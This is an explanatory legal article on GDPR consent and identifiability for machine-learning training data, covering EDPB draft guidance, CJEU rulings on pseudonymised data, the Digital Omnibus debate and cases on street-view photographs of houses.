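# Consent and identifiability under the GDPR in machine-learning training data

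## What the GDPR covers and how a training set is made

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted it on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive. A directive sets a goal that each country writes into its own law, and after two decades the national versions had diverged. A regulation applies directly, in the same words, in every member state. Article 1 gives the GDPR two objectives: to protect people when others process their personal data, and to keep such data moving freely between member states.

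The term "machine learning" does not appear in the GDPR. The European Union wrote in the preamble that protection should not depend on the techniques used, so the same articles apply to a firm that trains a model on its customers' letters and a firm that keeps their addresses in a card index.

Personal data are any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means of identification that someone else is reasonably likely to use. The protection applies regardless of nationality or residence. The GDPR does not cover data about companies as such or data about the dead, though member states may make their own rules for the dead. Police work and national security have separate rules. The GDPR also exempts individuals acting in a purely personal or household capacity, so a tenant who photographs her living room for her family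 needs no legal ground to do it. Her exemption does not cover a company that later copies the picture from her public profile, because the company's own activity is commercial.

Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines "processing" as any operation or set of operations on personal data, including collection, storage, consultation, use and erasure. Keeping a file of personal data on a disk without ever opening it is therefore processing, and so is deleting it.

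### The actors

Each member state has at least one supervisory authority, an independent public regulator that handles complaints, investigates firms and can fine them. These authorities work together in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance and settles disputes between them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) makes the final rulings on what the GDPR means, usually when a national court sends it a question.

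Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person the data relate to. The controller decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process the data, and has most of the duties. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, as a cloud host or a labelling contractor does.

Regulators determine each party's role by looking at who in fact made the decisions, not at contracts alone. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply this to scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. If a developer hires a firm to scrape for it and gives documented instructions on the sources and kinds of data, the developer is generally the controller and the firm may be a processor. If the scraper built the dataset for its own purposes and the developer obtained it later, each is in principle responsible for its own processing, and the scraper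 is not responsible for the developer's re-use. Two organisations can also be joint controllers. In the EDPB's example, they decide together to develop a model and agree on the collection criteria, then one scrapes the data and the other trains the model.

### Principles and lawful bases

In Article 5 the European Union laid down the principles that a controller must respect in all its processing:

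- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have a legal ground, treat people fairly and be open with them.
- Purpose limitation: collect data for specified purposes and do not re-use them in incompatible ways.
- Data minimisation: process no more than the purpose needs.
- Accuracy: keep data correct, and erase or fix what is wrong.
- Storage limitation: keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose needs.
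- Integrity and confidentiality: guard against leaks, loss and unlawful use.
- Accountability: be able to demonstrate all of this.

Accountability is difficult with a scraped dataset. The EDPB acknowledges that an organisation collecting data at this scale may struggle to work out exactly what personal data it holds, and about whom, but still requires the controller to comply with the principle.

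Processing personal data is lawful only if at least one of the six bases in Article 6(1) applies: (a) the data subject has consented, or the processing is necessary (b) for a contract with that person, or for steps they requested before entering into one; (c) to comply with a legal obligation; (d) to protect someone's vital interests; (e) for a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority; or (f) for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's interests or rights override them. Consent is listed first but has no priority over the other bases. For special categories of data, such as data revealing health or religion, the controller also needs an exception under Article 9.

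### From collection to release

A training set is the collection of examples from which a model learns, such as photographs of houses labelled with their prices, or a few billion web pages. The EDPB divides the process of building one from scraped material into four steps. The builder first sets criteria for what to collect and which sources to leave out, such as sites that oppose scraping through a robots.txt file (instructions to automated visitors) or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop them). The scraper then copies the chosen material into storage, a step called extraction. Next, the builder cleans the data by removing duplicates, leftover web code and anything else unneeded, and by putting dates and numbers into one format. Finally, the builder discards low-quality content and arranges the rest in a usable form.

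How narrow the scraping criteria are matters more than the software. A targeted scrape might collect only pages in one language or on one subject. In an untargeted scrape, the program follows every link it finds, so a short list of addresses can grow into a large part of the internet. The EDPB worries that a controller who scrapes this way will know little about what it has collected.

The next steps are labelling, training and release. The table shows every step in the sequence alongside the matching operations from Article 4(2), which gives them as examples of processing. The matches are an interpretation of the article, whose list is not exhaustive.

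| Stage | What the builder does | Operations in Article 4(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Scrapes pages, takes photographs, buys a file or receives uploads | Collection, recording |
| Storage | Keeps the copies, including backups | Storage, organisation |
| Filtering | Removes duplicates and unwanted content, blurs faces | Retrieval, alteration, erasure |
| Labelling | Has a person or a program examine each item and attach a description | Consultation, combination |
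| Training | Runs the examples through the model and adjusts its parameters | Use |
| Release | Publishes or sells the dataset, or puts the model on the market | Disclosure, dissemination |

Choosing the criteria is the only stage that comes before any processing, because the builder does not yet have anyone's data. From collection onwards, each stage that involves personal data is processing and needs a lawful basis. Whether releasing a model, as opposed to a dataset, discloses personal data depends on what the model has retained. Blurring faces an hour after the download is worth doing because it keeps them out of training, but the company has still collected and stored them. A lawful basis for collecting photographs does not automatically cover training on them. Article 4(2) defines processing to include a "set of operations", so a controller pursuing one purpose can justify several stages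 together, but the justification has to cover all of those stages and not only the collection.

When a dataset mixes personal data with other material, the GDPR governs only the processing of the personal data. This limit is of little help to a builder who cannot tell the two apart.

Which of these duties is hardest to meet depends on how the builder obtained the data. For example, a bank may have photographs of houses in its old mortgage files. It collected them to grant loans, so training a model on them is a new purpose. Unless the new use rests on consent or on a specific law, Article 6(4) requires the bank to check that the two purposes are compatible. It must consider, among other things, the link between the purposes, the context of the original collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. The EDPB's scraping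 guidelines do not cover an organisation's own data, but they state that data protection law still applies to such data.

When a builder scrapes training data, it has no relationship with the people in the data and often no practical way to reach them. Most of them do not know that their data has been copied.

The buyer of a dataset is still a controller for its own use of the data, and has to ask what the dataset contains and how the seller obtained it. The guidelines do not cover brokers who scrape data only to supply others and do not train models themselves, but that does not exempt those brokers from the GDPR.

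Consent is easiest to get from volunteers, because the builder can explain the project to each person and ask before collecting any data. But a volunteer's picture of a kitchen may also show a flatmate or the flatmate's letters, and the flatmate has not consented.

### Which texts carry authority

The GDPR's articles take precedence over its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble. The recitals help to interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. Much of the argument about identifiability draws on Recital 26. Judges also read the articles in the light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 8 of the Charter guarantees the protection of personal data, although the GDPR's preamble adds that this right is not absolute.

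Next come the judgments of the CJEU, whose reading of the GDPR binds national courts and regulators. Decisions by those courts and regulators rank below them. Such a decision settles the case in hand, and a French ruling may persuade a German court but cannot bind it. Guidance from the EDPB is not law, and a court may reject it. Firms follow it all the same, because the regulators who wrote it are the ones who would investigate them. (When the EDPB settles a formal dispute between authorities, by contrast, its decision does bind them.)

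Few of the sources in the upper part of this ranking deal with AI. The first generative AI case to reach the CJEU concerns the rights of press publishers, not data protection, and has so far produced only an Advocate General's opinion, which does not bind the judges (Pliauškaitė, *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, 3 December 2026). Anyone with a question about personal data in generative AI training therefore has to argue from judgments on other subjects. The EDPB itself draws on *GC and Others*, a case about search engines, when it addresses sensitive data collected by accident.

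Much of the most specific guidance is also provisional. On 7 July 2026 the EDPB adopted the scraping guidelines and its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) as version 1.0 for public consultation, and it took comments until 30 October. No final version of either appears to exist yet. In mid-November the EDPB still offered only the first version of the scraping guidelines, and the news from its latest plenary, reported on 13 November, was a statement on contract clauses for data transfers. The wording may well change. The EDPB's guidelines on blockchain went through the same procedure, and the EDPB released the final text along with a version that tracks the changes, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC.

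The GDPR may change too. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill to amend the GDPR and other digital laws, including provisions on the definition of personal data and on AI training (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Parliament should reach its position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can start only after that.

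The current text of the GDPR remains in force until those negotiations produce a law. The Parliament adopted a separate bill with a similar name, Omnibus IV, on 24 November 2026, and Pliauškaitė notes that it now awaits the Council's final approval. It would change the GDPR only slightly, by exempting companies with up to 1,000 employees, within certain financial limits, from keeping records of processing that is unlikely to put people at high risk.

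### The house-photo dataset

In a hypothetical example, a US company gathers 1,000,000 photographs of house fronts and rooms from property listings and street-level cameras, including 200,000 from EU countries. Each photograph carries a date and a location, and some show faces, medicines or religious objects. The company uses the photographs to train a model that estimates a home's value and condition, and sells the model to lenders in France and Germany.

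If the GDPR applies to this company, the company is the controller for everything from the first download to the sale, because it alone decides what to gather and why. A contractor that grades the condition of each kitchen on the company's instructions would be a processor. A French lender that runs the model on an applicant's home is a controller for that use, because it runs the model for its own purposes, even if it never sees a training photograph. The possible data subjects include the owners who put their homes up for sale, tenants, a neighbour at a window, and whoever left the medicines on the shelf. The company could discard the medicine photographs at the filtering stage, but by then it would already have collected and stored them.

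The EDPB's scraping guidelines only partly fit this company's case. They concern generative AI, which creates new text, images or sound, while the house model only returns an estimate. They also concern scraping from the web, so they cover the listing photographs but cover the street-level ones only if the company copied them from a website. Most of their reasoning rests on GDPR articles that apply to any kind of model, so a regulator could reasonably extend it to this one, though it would be arguing by analogy from a draft.

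## Deciding whether a dataset contains personal data

The GDPR imposes no duties on builders for anonymous data, so the first decision about any dataset is whether it contains personal data. Under Article 4(1), data are personal if they relate to a living person who is identified or identifiable. Data that don't meet both conditions are anonymous. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation add that the answer can depend on who holds the data, so the same file can be personal data for one company and anonymous for another.

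### Information that relates to a person

In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an open-book exam and asked the examining institute for his script. The institute refused, and the Irish Data Protection Commissioner agreed, taking the view that exam scripts are not generally personal data. Nowak's answers had all three links to him. They showed what he knew, the institute had collected them to assess him, and the result affected his chances of entering the profession. The examiner's comments related to both Nowak and the examiner.

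Data relate to a person if they are linked to that person by content, purpose or effect, and any one of these links is enough. The link by content is usually obvious, as with a medical record or a video of someone. Data that seem to be about things can still relate to a person through their purpose or effect. In the EDPB's examples, a car's service record relates to the mechanic if the garage uses it to measure the mechanic's productivity, and the value of a house relates to the owner if a tax office uses it to calculate the owner's bill. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes relate to the drivers, because they also show when each driver takes a break. For a link by effect, the EDPB looks for a concrete possibility that someone could treat the person differently as a result of the processing.

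A builder cannot tell from the file alone whether records relate to a person, because that can depend on how the records are used. Repair records may relate to nobody when a company uses them to train a model that predicts gearbox failures, but the same records relate to the mechanics if the company uses them to train a model that ranks mechanics.

Statistics about a group can also relate to individuals, if someone can extract one person's information from them. Suppose a company reports an average salary of €40,000 for a team of five, then €42,000 after a sixth person joins. Total pay has risen from €200,000 to €252,000, so the new colleague earns €52,000, provided nobody else's pay has changed.

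### Identifiability in the case law

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, deciding whether someone is identifiable requires considering all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, "either by the controller or by another person". Lawyers argued for years over the words "another person". On an absolute reading, data are personal for everyone as long as anyone can identify the person. On a relative reading, the answer depends on whether a particular holder could realistically identify the person, including with help from others. The CJEU has adopted the relative approach, but in most of the cases leading to it, the court also broadened the range of people whose help counts.

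In *Breyer* (2016), Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the federal government because its websites logged visitors' IP addresses. The addresses were dynamic, meaning that a visitor's internet provider assigned a new one for each connection, and only the provider knew which customer had been using it. The CJEU, applying the 1995 directive, held that data can be personal even if no single party has all the information needed to identify someone. The addresses were personal data for the government if it had a legal way to get the rest of the information from the provider, whether or not it had ever done so for Breyer. German law appeared to offer one, since a website operator could turn to the authorities after a cyberattack, and they could obtain the customer's details.

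The CJEU also held in *Breyer*, and has repeated since, that a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would require so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant.

In *Scania* (2023), a German association of car-parts dealers wanted the truck maker Scania to supply vehicle identification numbers along with its repair information. Such a number identifies a truck, but the registration certificate shows it next to the holder's name and address. The CJEU held that the number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably make that match. If the independent dealers could make it, the numbers were personal data for them and also, indirectly, for Scania when it made the numbers available. Someone who shares a dataset with no interest in people's identities can therefore become responsible for personal data because of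 what the recipients can do.

IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, designed a system that records website visitors' choices about tracking in a short code called the TC String. In *IAB Europe* (2024), the CJEU held that the code was personal data even though it contains no name, because someone could combine it with an identifier such as an IP address to identify the user. IAB Europe objected that it could not combine the two itself and had no direct access to the data. The CJEU rejected this objection because the association's members had to give it, on request, the information it would need to identify users.

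On the same day, 7 March 2024, the CJEU decided *OC v Commission*. The EU's anti-fraud office had published a press release about a Greek scientist whom it suspected of fraud with a research grant. It omitted her name but included details such as the size of the grant and the fact that her father worked at the university concerned. A journalist worked out who she was. The CJEU held that the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, had made a legal error by treating the risk of identification as insignificant. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which supervises the EU's own institutions, later explained in a court pleading that the CJEU had looked first at the kind of data in the press release and then at who might identify someone from them. Those people were its readers, who certainly included journalists.

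The CJEU decided *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*SRB*) on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU body that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in June 2017, the SRB had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, and it invited them to comment. It passed some of the comments to Deloitte, a consultancy it had hired to assess how the failure had affected these people, according to SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). It first replaced the names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to people, as datenschutz notizen explains in *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor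 (EDPS) upheld their complaints, the General Court annulled its decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

The CJEU first held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. Stripping the usernames from forum posts therefore removes one identifier, but each opinion still relates to the person who wrote it. The only remaining question is whether that person is identifiable.

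The CJEU held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They may be anonymous for a recipient if the codes and other safeguards actually prevent that recipient from tracing them to people, including by cross-checking them against other information. Stalla-Bourdillon notes in *Between nuance and caution* that the CJEU had not previously addressed transfers of pseudonymised data in these terms.

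The other half of the judgment favoured the complainants. The law required the SRB to tell them who would receive their data, and the SRB argued that this duty did not apply if the data were anonymous for Deloitte. The CJEU disagreed because the duty arises when the controller collects the data and is part of the relationship between the controller and the data subject. Identifiability therefore has to be assessed from the controller's perspective at that moment. The SRB knew who was commenting when it collected the comments, so it should have told them about Deloitte, even if Deloitte could not identify them later. Likewise, a hospital that collects scans and sends coded copies to an AI developer has to tell patients about the developer, even if the developer could never trace a scan to a patient.

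*SRB* concerns a separate regulation that applies to EU institutions. But the CJEU called that regulation's definition of personal data essentially identical to the GDPR's, and *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (Data Protection Report, 2025) concludes that the findings apply equally to the GDPR.

### The EDPB's draft test

The EDPB drew on these judgments for its draft guidelines. It defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. On a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, neither detail alone identifies anyone. If only one person is doing both, the combination identifies that person, even if nobody knows their name.

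In another of its examples, which is closer to commercial practice, several websites tell an advertising company which pages each visitor reads and attach a code that they compute from the visitor's device. The company never receives a name, an IP address or an email address, but it recognises the same visitor from site to site and picks adverts for them, so in the EDPB's view it has identified them. Deleting the column of names from a training set is therefore not enough to show that the data is anonymous if someone could still use the remaining columns to pick people out.

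Data counts as anonymous if the chance of identification is insignificant in reality, even if it is not zero. To judge that chance, the EDPB considers how unique and precise the records are, who has access to them, and what other information exists. It also considers how much time and money it would take to get that information, and what technology is available or foreseeable. It proposes three technical criteria for testing a dataset, which cover isolating records, linking them and drawing inferences from them. If the holder of the data can buy the skills needed to identify people, those skills count as its own. In one example, a company finds that a technique would re-identify people in data it wants to share. Its business partner could not carry out the technique but could easily hire someone who can, so the technique counts as one of the partner's means of identification.

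The EDPB gives very different weight to the standard reasons data holders offer for why they would never identify anyone. It gives the most weight to a legal ban, because people generally obey the law, and so it presumes that they will not use a prohibited means of identification. Evidence of a concrete risk can rebut this presumption, for example evidence that nobody enforces the ban, that someone would gain from breaking it, that the data are badly protected, or that others have broken the ban in similar situations.

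The EDPB illustrates this with a media company that wants to share data with a local authority. Only someone with the company's confidential records could identify the people in the data. The authority obeys the law and will not break into the company's servers, so the data are anonymous for the authority. But the company's security is out of date, hackers have broken into its systems before, and some potential attackers are outside the reach of EU law. An attacker who intercepted the shared file could probably steal the confidential records too, so the data are not anonymous for such an attacker. The company decides to improve its security before it tests the data again.

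A promise in a contract is not a legal ban, even if it binds the parties. The EDPB accepts that contract terms can affect what people are likely to do, but only as a complement to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore the terms. On this view, a company cannot rely mainly on a clause in which the buyer promises not to re-identify anyone.

Lack of motive is even weaker evidence that people will not be identified. An organisation's motives are hard to prove and may change, and people sometimes identify others by accident or because someone forces them to. The EDPB prefers to ask what re-identified data would be worth to the holder, in money or otherwise, and whether this offsets the cost, effort and risk of re-identifying people. The value need not depend on how sensitive the data are. For example, an advertiser might pay to know a person's hobby even if it is not secret.

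Outsourcing the analysis of data does not change whether the data is personal. If a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis on its behalf, the EDPB judges the agency's copy from the retailer's perspective, so the agency is a processor of personal data. Otherwise, a controller could escape the law by hiring a contractor who does not know the names. But if a hospital gives coded excerpts from patient records to an independent institute that decides for itself what to research, the EDPB judges the institute's copy from the institute's own perspective.

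The EDPB's rule on passing data on, which it takes from *Scania* and *SRB*, applies when it is reasonably likely that a holder can transfer the data to a third party and impossible to rule out that the third party has realistic means of identifying people. The data are then personal for the transfer and for whatever the recipient does with them afterwards. They also become personal, indirectly, for the sender, even if the sender could not have identified anyone alone.

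Taken literally, this rule could override the relative approach, because almost anyone who has a file can send it to someone. Elsewhere in the draft, the EDPB limits the rule by excluding parties who have no access to the data and are unlikely to get any, and by considering how likely the whole chain of steps is, from the first transfer to the identification. But "cannot be ruled out" is a much lower threshold than "reasonably likely", and the draft does not make clear how much a sender must investigate a recipient.

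### Publishing a dataset openly

The relative approach does little to help the publisher of a dataset that anyone can download. The EDPB assesses data meant for independent use by recipients from the perspective of those who will have access, which here means everyone with an internet connection. Its list of people who might identify someone includes neighbours and colleagues, investigative journalists, unethical companies, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. A publisher does not have to consider all of them in every case, but it cannot control who downloads the file or know what other information they have.

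The usual safeguards are also weaker once a dataset is published. A licence that forbids re-identification is only a contract term, and a statutory ban has less force against people whom EU law does not reach. The publisher cannot recall copies if a new technique makes identification possible years later. The EDPB expects data to become personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and it recommends that holders reassess their data from time to time. If some downloaders can identify people, the data are personal for the publisher too, at least for the act of publishing.

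Publishers therefore have to aim for data that are anonymous even to the best-equipped person who might realistically try to identify someone. In practice this is close to the absolute reading, although the law still requires only that the risk of identification be insignificant. A builder who gives the same file to one research institute, on a secure system that does not allow copying, has a much better chance of showing that the file is anonymous for that institute.

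The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If even one record in 1,000 fails this test, the holder must either handle that record separately or treat the whole set as containing personal data. Anonymising the data is itself processing, so the builder needs a lawful basis for that step too. The builder must not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

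The house-photo dataset contains personal data whether or not a picture of an empty house relates to its owner. A photograph of a neighbour at a window relates to that neighbour by its content, and the company could use the photograph's location to find out who lives there. As long as the company handles all the photographs together, it has to treat the whole collection as containing personal data. Removing the locations before sending kitchen pictures to its labelling contractor would be sensible, but the GDPR would still apply to the contractor, because the contractor works on the company's behalf and the company can still identify people. The lenders receive only the model, so whether the photographs are personal data matters to them only if they can get access to the collection. If the company published the collection, it would also have to consider everyone who might recognise a street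 or a living room.

### The dispute over the definition

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed adding an entity-based test to Article 4(1). Under the wording in the National Law Review, information about a person would not be personal data for an entity that cannot identify that person with the means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else can. A potential later recipient's ability to identify the person would not by itself make the information personal for that entity. The Commission also wanted the power to specify, in implementing acts, when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain entities.

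Foley & Lardner's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation impact on the GDPR's Definition* predicts that companies might be able to train AI on pseudonymised data without restrictions, or export it from the EU without the usual safeguards, if the recipient cannot reasonably identify anyone.

According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", and that the negative wording would probably increase legal uncertainty. They also opposed the implementing acts because these would let the Commission decide how far data protection law extends. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EDPS head Wojciech Wiewiórowski said the change "would significantly narrow the concept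 of personal data".

Supporters reply that the law already works this way. Hickman, a lawyer quoted on the website of the law firm White & Case (2026), says that the Commission is "effectively codifying" the *SRB* judgment. This is largely right for the first two parts of the proposal. The CJEU held that data can be personal for one party and not for another, depending on the realistic means of identifying the person.

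It is much less convincing for the part about later recipients. In *Scania*, the CJEU held that data can become personal for a sender because the recipients can identify people from it, and it relied on that reasoning again in *SRB*. Under the Commission's wording, a company that could not identify anyone itself might sell or publish a dataset and leave all the duties to the recipients. A defender of the proposal could argue that the words "merely" and "potential" exclude only hypothetical recipients, but if the Commission intended that, it could have said so more clearly.

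The member states' governments removed the new definition early on. After the first compromise text of February 2026, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion but warned that a new recital might still encourage too broad a reading of the relative approach. It argued that pseudonymised datasets often remain identifiable once someone shares them or correlates them with other data. EDRi had reason to worry, because under the draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a compilation of national comments from March, passing information to third parties who can identify someone makes it personal data "only for" those third parties. The EDPB, however, reads the case law as making the data personal for the sender too. In the same compilation, Austria welcomed the decision to keep the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to continue discussing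 a new one.

In April the Cypriot presidency of the Council proposed a compromise. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), records that a majority of governments wanted to leave Article 4(1) unchanged. The presidency instead suggested a new Article 29a, which would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. This did not satisfy critics who think regulators already read the GDPR too broadly. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary in favour of reform, repeats an earlier warning that the authorities which had turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" would read any new exemptions narrowly.

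In August, Germany and Sweden still wanted to exclude information from the GDPR when the organisation holding it cannot identify the person, while Portugal wanted no change, as Tar reported in *Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus* (2026). A compromise draft of 3 September left the general definition alone but provided that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, according to Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026).

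Press accounts of the mandate the governments agreed on 21 October differ in emphasis. White describes it as keeping the existing definition and adding standards for pseudonymisation. Rijo, in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), calls it a relative definition of personal data supported by a new article on pseudonymisation. Both can be right if the governments kept the September approach, which left Article 4(1) unchanged but accepted much of the Commission's idea in another article. That would still be narrower than the Commission's proposal, which was not limited to pseudonymised data. A scraper whose files never had codes or a key could have relied on the Commission's wording, but would find it harder to rely on an article about pseudonymisation.

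## Photographs of homes and other indirect identifiers

A house is an object, so a photograph of one is personal data only if something links it to an identifiable person. In the EDPB's tax example, the link is the purpose for which a tax office uses the house's value. Under the EDPB's draft, this kind of link exists if someone is likely to use the information to evaluate a person, treat them in a particular way or influence them, even if nobody has done so yet.

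A home can also help identify someone. The EDPB notes that an identifying detail can concern an object connected with a person rather than the person themselves. Records of a phone's movements may contain no name, but the place where the phone spends most nights is probably where its owner sleeps. Journalists at netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk found data brokers trading location data precise enough to reveal people's habits, the sensitive places they visited, and where they lived and worked. Hamburg's regulator, the HmbBfDI, followed up by testing a local company's dating app. According to the regulator's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the app sent users' exact positions to advertising partners, even after users had withdrawn their agreement in the consent box. The company has since stopped this.

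A picture of a home may describe the residents, help someone identify them, or both. Regulators and courts have reached different conclusions about house photographs, partly because they stopped at different steps of the legal test and partly because some were deciding whether publication was lawful rather than whether the photograph was personal data.

### Regulators on street views

Most of the law on pictures of houses comes from disputes about Google Street View, which publishes street-level photographs on an online map and blurs faces and number plates.

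Ireland's Data Protection Commission has the simplest position. In *I have a concern about an image available on Google Street View*, a page of advice to the public, it states that "street views of property or family pets do not constitute personal data", so nobody has a right to have them erased. The Commission gives no reasons, but it accepts on the same page that a person may be identifiable in a street view despite the blurring. Its view therefore seems to be that a picture of a building, unlike one of a passer-by, does not relate to anyone.

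There is a case for this view, since Google photographs streets to show what they look like and doesn't assess the people who live there. But the Commission's rule covers every street view of every property, which is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's judgment in *Scania*, where the number on a truck was personal data for anyone who could reasonably match it to the holder. If a truck's number can relate to a person, it is difficult to see why a picture of that person's home, displayed at its address, never could.

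German regulators assume the opposite, that a house front can be personal data, though they do not argue the point. In *Vorabwidersprüche bei StreetView und vergleichbaren Diensten* (2020), the Datenschutzkonferenz, which brings together the federal and state authorities, decided that legitimate interest can justify publishing street views, including house fronts and the private land beside the road. But when weighing the interests, the provider must take account of requests for blurring, which can cover house fronts. The authorities based these requests on the GDPR's rights to erasure and objection, which apply only to personal data.

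Google must blur the front of a house in Street View if an owner or tenant asks. Hamburg's regulator, the HmbBfDI, explains that the cameras pass close to the house, so a picture can reveal the condition of the building, the model and condition of the cars parked outside, and sometimes part of a living room. The regulator sided with Google when some people made the same request about the three-dimensional aerial views in Google Earth. Those views can show that a house has a conservatory or a pool, but they come from aircraft and satellites, and their resolution is too low for concrete conclusions about the residents' private lives. The public's interest in finding its way around therefore usually prevails.

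The HmbBfDI weighed the interests for both services and reached different results because the pictures differ in detail. It did not say that aerial views fall outside the GDPR. So in Hamburg the amount of detail affects the strength of a resident's objection, while in Ireland the objection fails at the start because the picture shows a building.

The German practice is still in use. DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI releases FAQs on Google Street View's publication of new images* records that Hamburg's data protection authority told residents they could object to unpixelated house fronts when Google was preparing to publish new German images in 2023. Since 28 July 2026 Google has required proof of address with each request, according to *Neuerungen bei Google Street View* (2026), a press release from Saxony-Anhalt's data protection commissioner. Applicants can use a recent electricity bill with the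 name blacked out, and they still do not have to give a reason. Google wants to prevent mistaken and malicious requests, whose effects it cannot undo because it deletes the unblurred originals.

Luxembourg's position is less clear. In *Google Street View*, a guide to the right to object, its regulator, the CNPD, tells people they can ask Google for "additional blurring of a house, vehicle or any other identifiable element" if they think an image infringes their privacy. This suggests that the CNPD thinks a house can identify a person. But the list may only describe the options Google offers, so it is weaker evidence of a legal view than the German decision.

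Liechtenstein applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, and its regulator, the DSS, is more explicit. The DSS explained in 2024 that an objection under Article 21 can cover a house façade, according to DataGuidance's *DSS publishes article on legal basis for collection of Google Street View*. It added that it would forward complaints to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is responsible for Google in the EU. A homeowner who follows the DSS's advice could therefore have her complaint sent to an authority that does not consider the picture personal data.

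### What the courts decided

The German debate began before the GDPR. The parliament of Schleswig-Holstein received a legal opinion on Street View from its research service, *Gutachten zu Rechtsfragen betreffend den Internet-Dienst Google Street View* (Caspar, 2009). Caspar noted that almost everything has an owner, so almost any picture of a thing has some connection with a person. If every such connection counted, data protection law would cover nearly all photographs, which is still a problem today. Caspar therefore thought the strength of the connection had to matter.

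Caspar found a strong case for treating a picture of a house as personal data when it shows the house number. Anyone with a directory can then find out who lives there, and the upkeep of the house and garden suggests how well off they are, which might interest an advertiser, a lender or an employer. He was less sure about pictures without the number, because a stranger would usually have to visit the street to connect the picture with an address. But neighbours and colleagues may already know who lives there, and they can learn something about that person from rubbish in the front garden or snow left on the path. Caspar favoured a broad reading, under which a street view is personal data even without a house number if its coordinates lead to the address.

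Most German regulators already held this view. The authorities in Baden-Württemberg and Berlin considered pictures of buildings to be personal data, while North Rhine-Westphalia's regulator and Bremen's interior department did not. In November 2008 the Düsseldorfer Kreis, the regulators' forum for private-sector cases, agreed that photographs of buildings are "as a rule" personal data if coordinates locate them precisely enough to match them to an address, an owner and the residents.

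The Cologne Regional Court applied similar reasoning to a website about the city, where users could enter an address and see a photograph of the building. According to Moos, in *Court ruling on privacy aspects of geo-information Internet platform*, the court held on 13 January 2010 that the address and photograph together related to the building's residents. The plaintiff had not agreed to the publication but still lost, because German law at the time contained an exemption for the media. The court applied it because the site also offered descriptions of buildings, historical information and other editorial content. A company that only trains a model on house photographs could hardly claim the same exemption.

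The Itzehoe Regional Court's 2020 judgment appears to contradict the one from Cologne. The court refused to make Google blur a property owner's building and its surroundings in the overhead images on Google Maps and Google Earth. According to *Legitimate Interest for Personal Data Processing for "Google Maps" and "Google Earth"*, a summary by two PR Legal lawyers in CEE Legal Matters, the court saw no particular connection between the building's appearance and other data about its owner, such as a name and address.

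That remark is better read as a reason why the image did the owner little harm than as a finding that the image was not personal data. The same summary describes the court as weighing Google's legitimate interest against the owner's, which is necessary only for personal data. The facts also support this reading, since no people or details of family life were visible, and when someone typed in the address, the map marker landed between four plots of land, according to the technology blog Basic Thinking. The judgment was not yet final when the blog reported it.

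Caspar discusses an older case from Waldshut-Tiengen, which the objectors also lost. The publisher had not deliberately linked its pictures of buildings to house numbers or residents' addresses, although the court conceded that someone could make the link.

These judgments differ in outcome but are fairly easy to reconcile. In Cologne, the website tied each photograph to one address. In Itzehoe, the service did not single out the plot, and in Waldshut-Tiengen, the publisher had not made the link. A builder can reasonably infer that the most important factor is whether the record leads to a particular building. All three decisions come from regional courts, though, and two predate the GDPR, so they carry little formal authority. Ireland's position doesn't fit the pattern, because Street View's users can find a house by its address.

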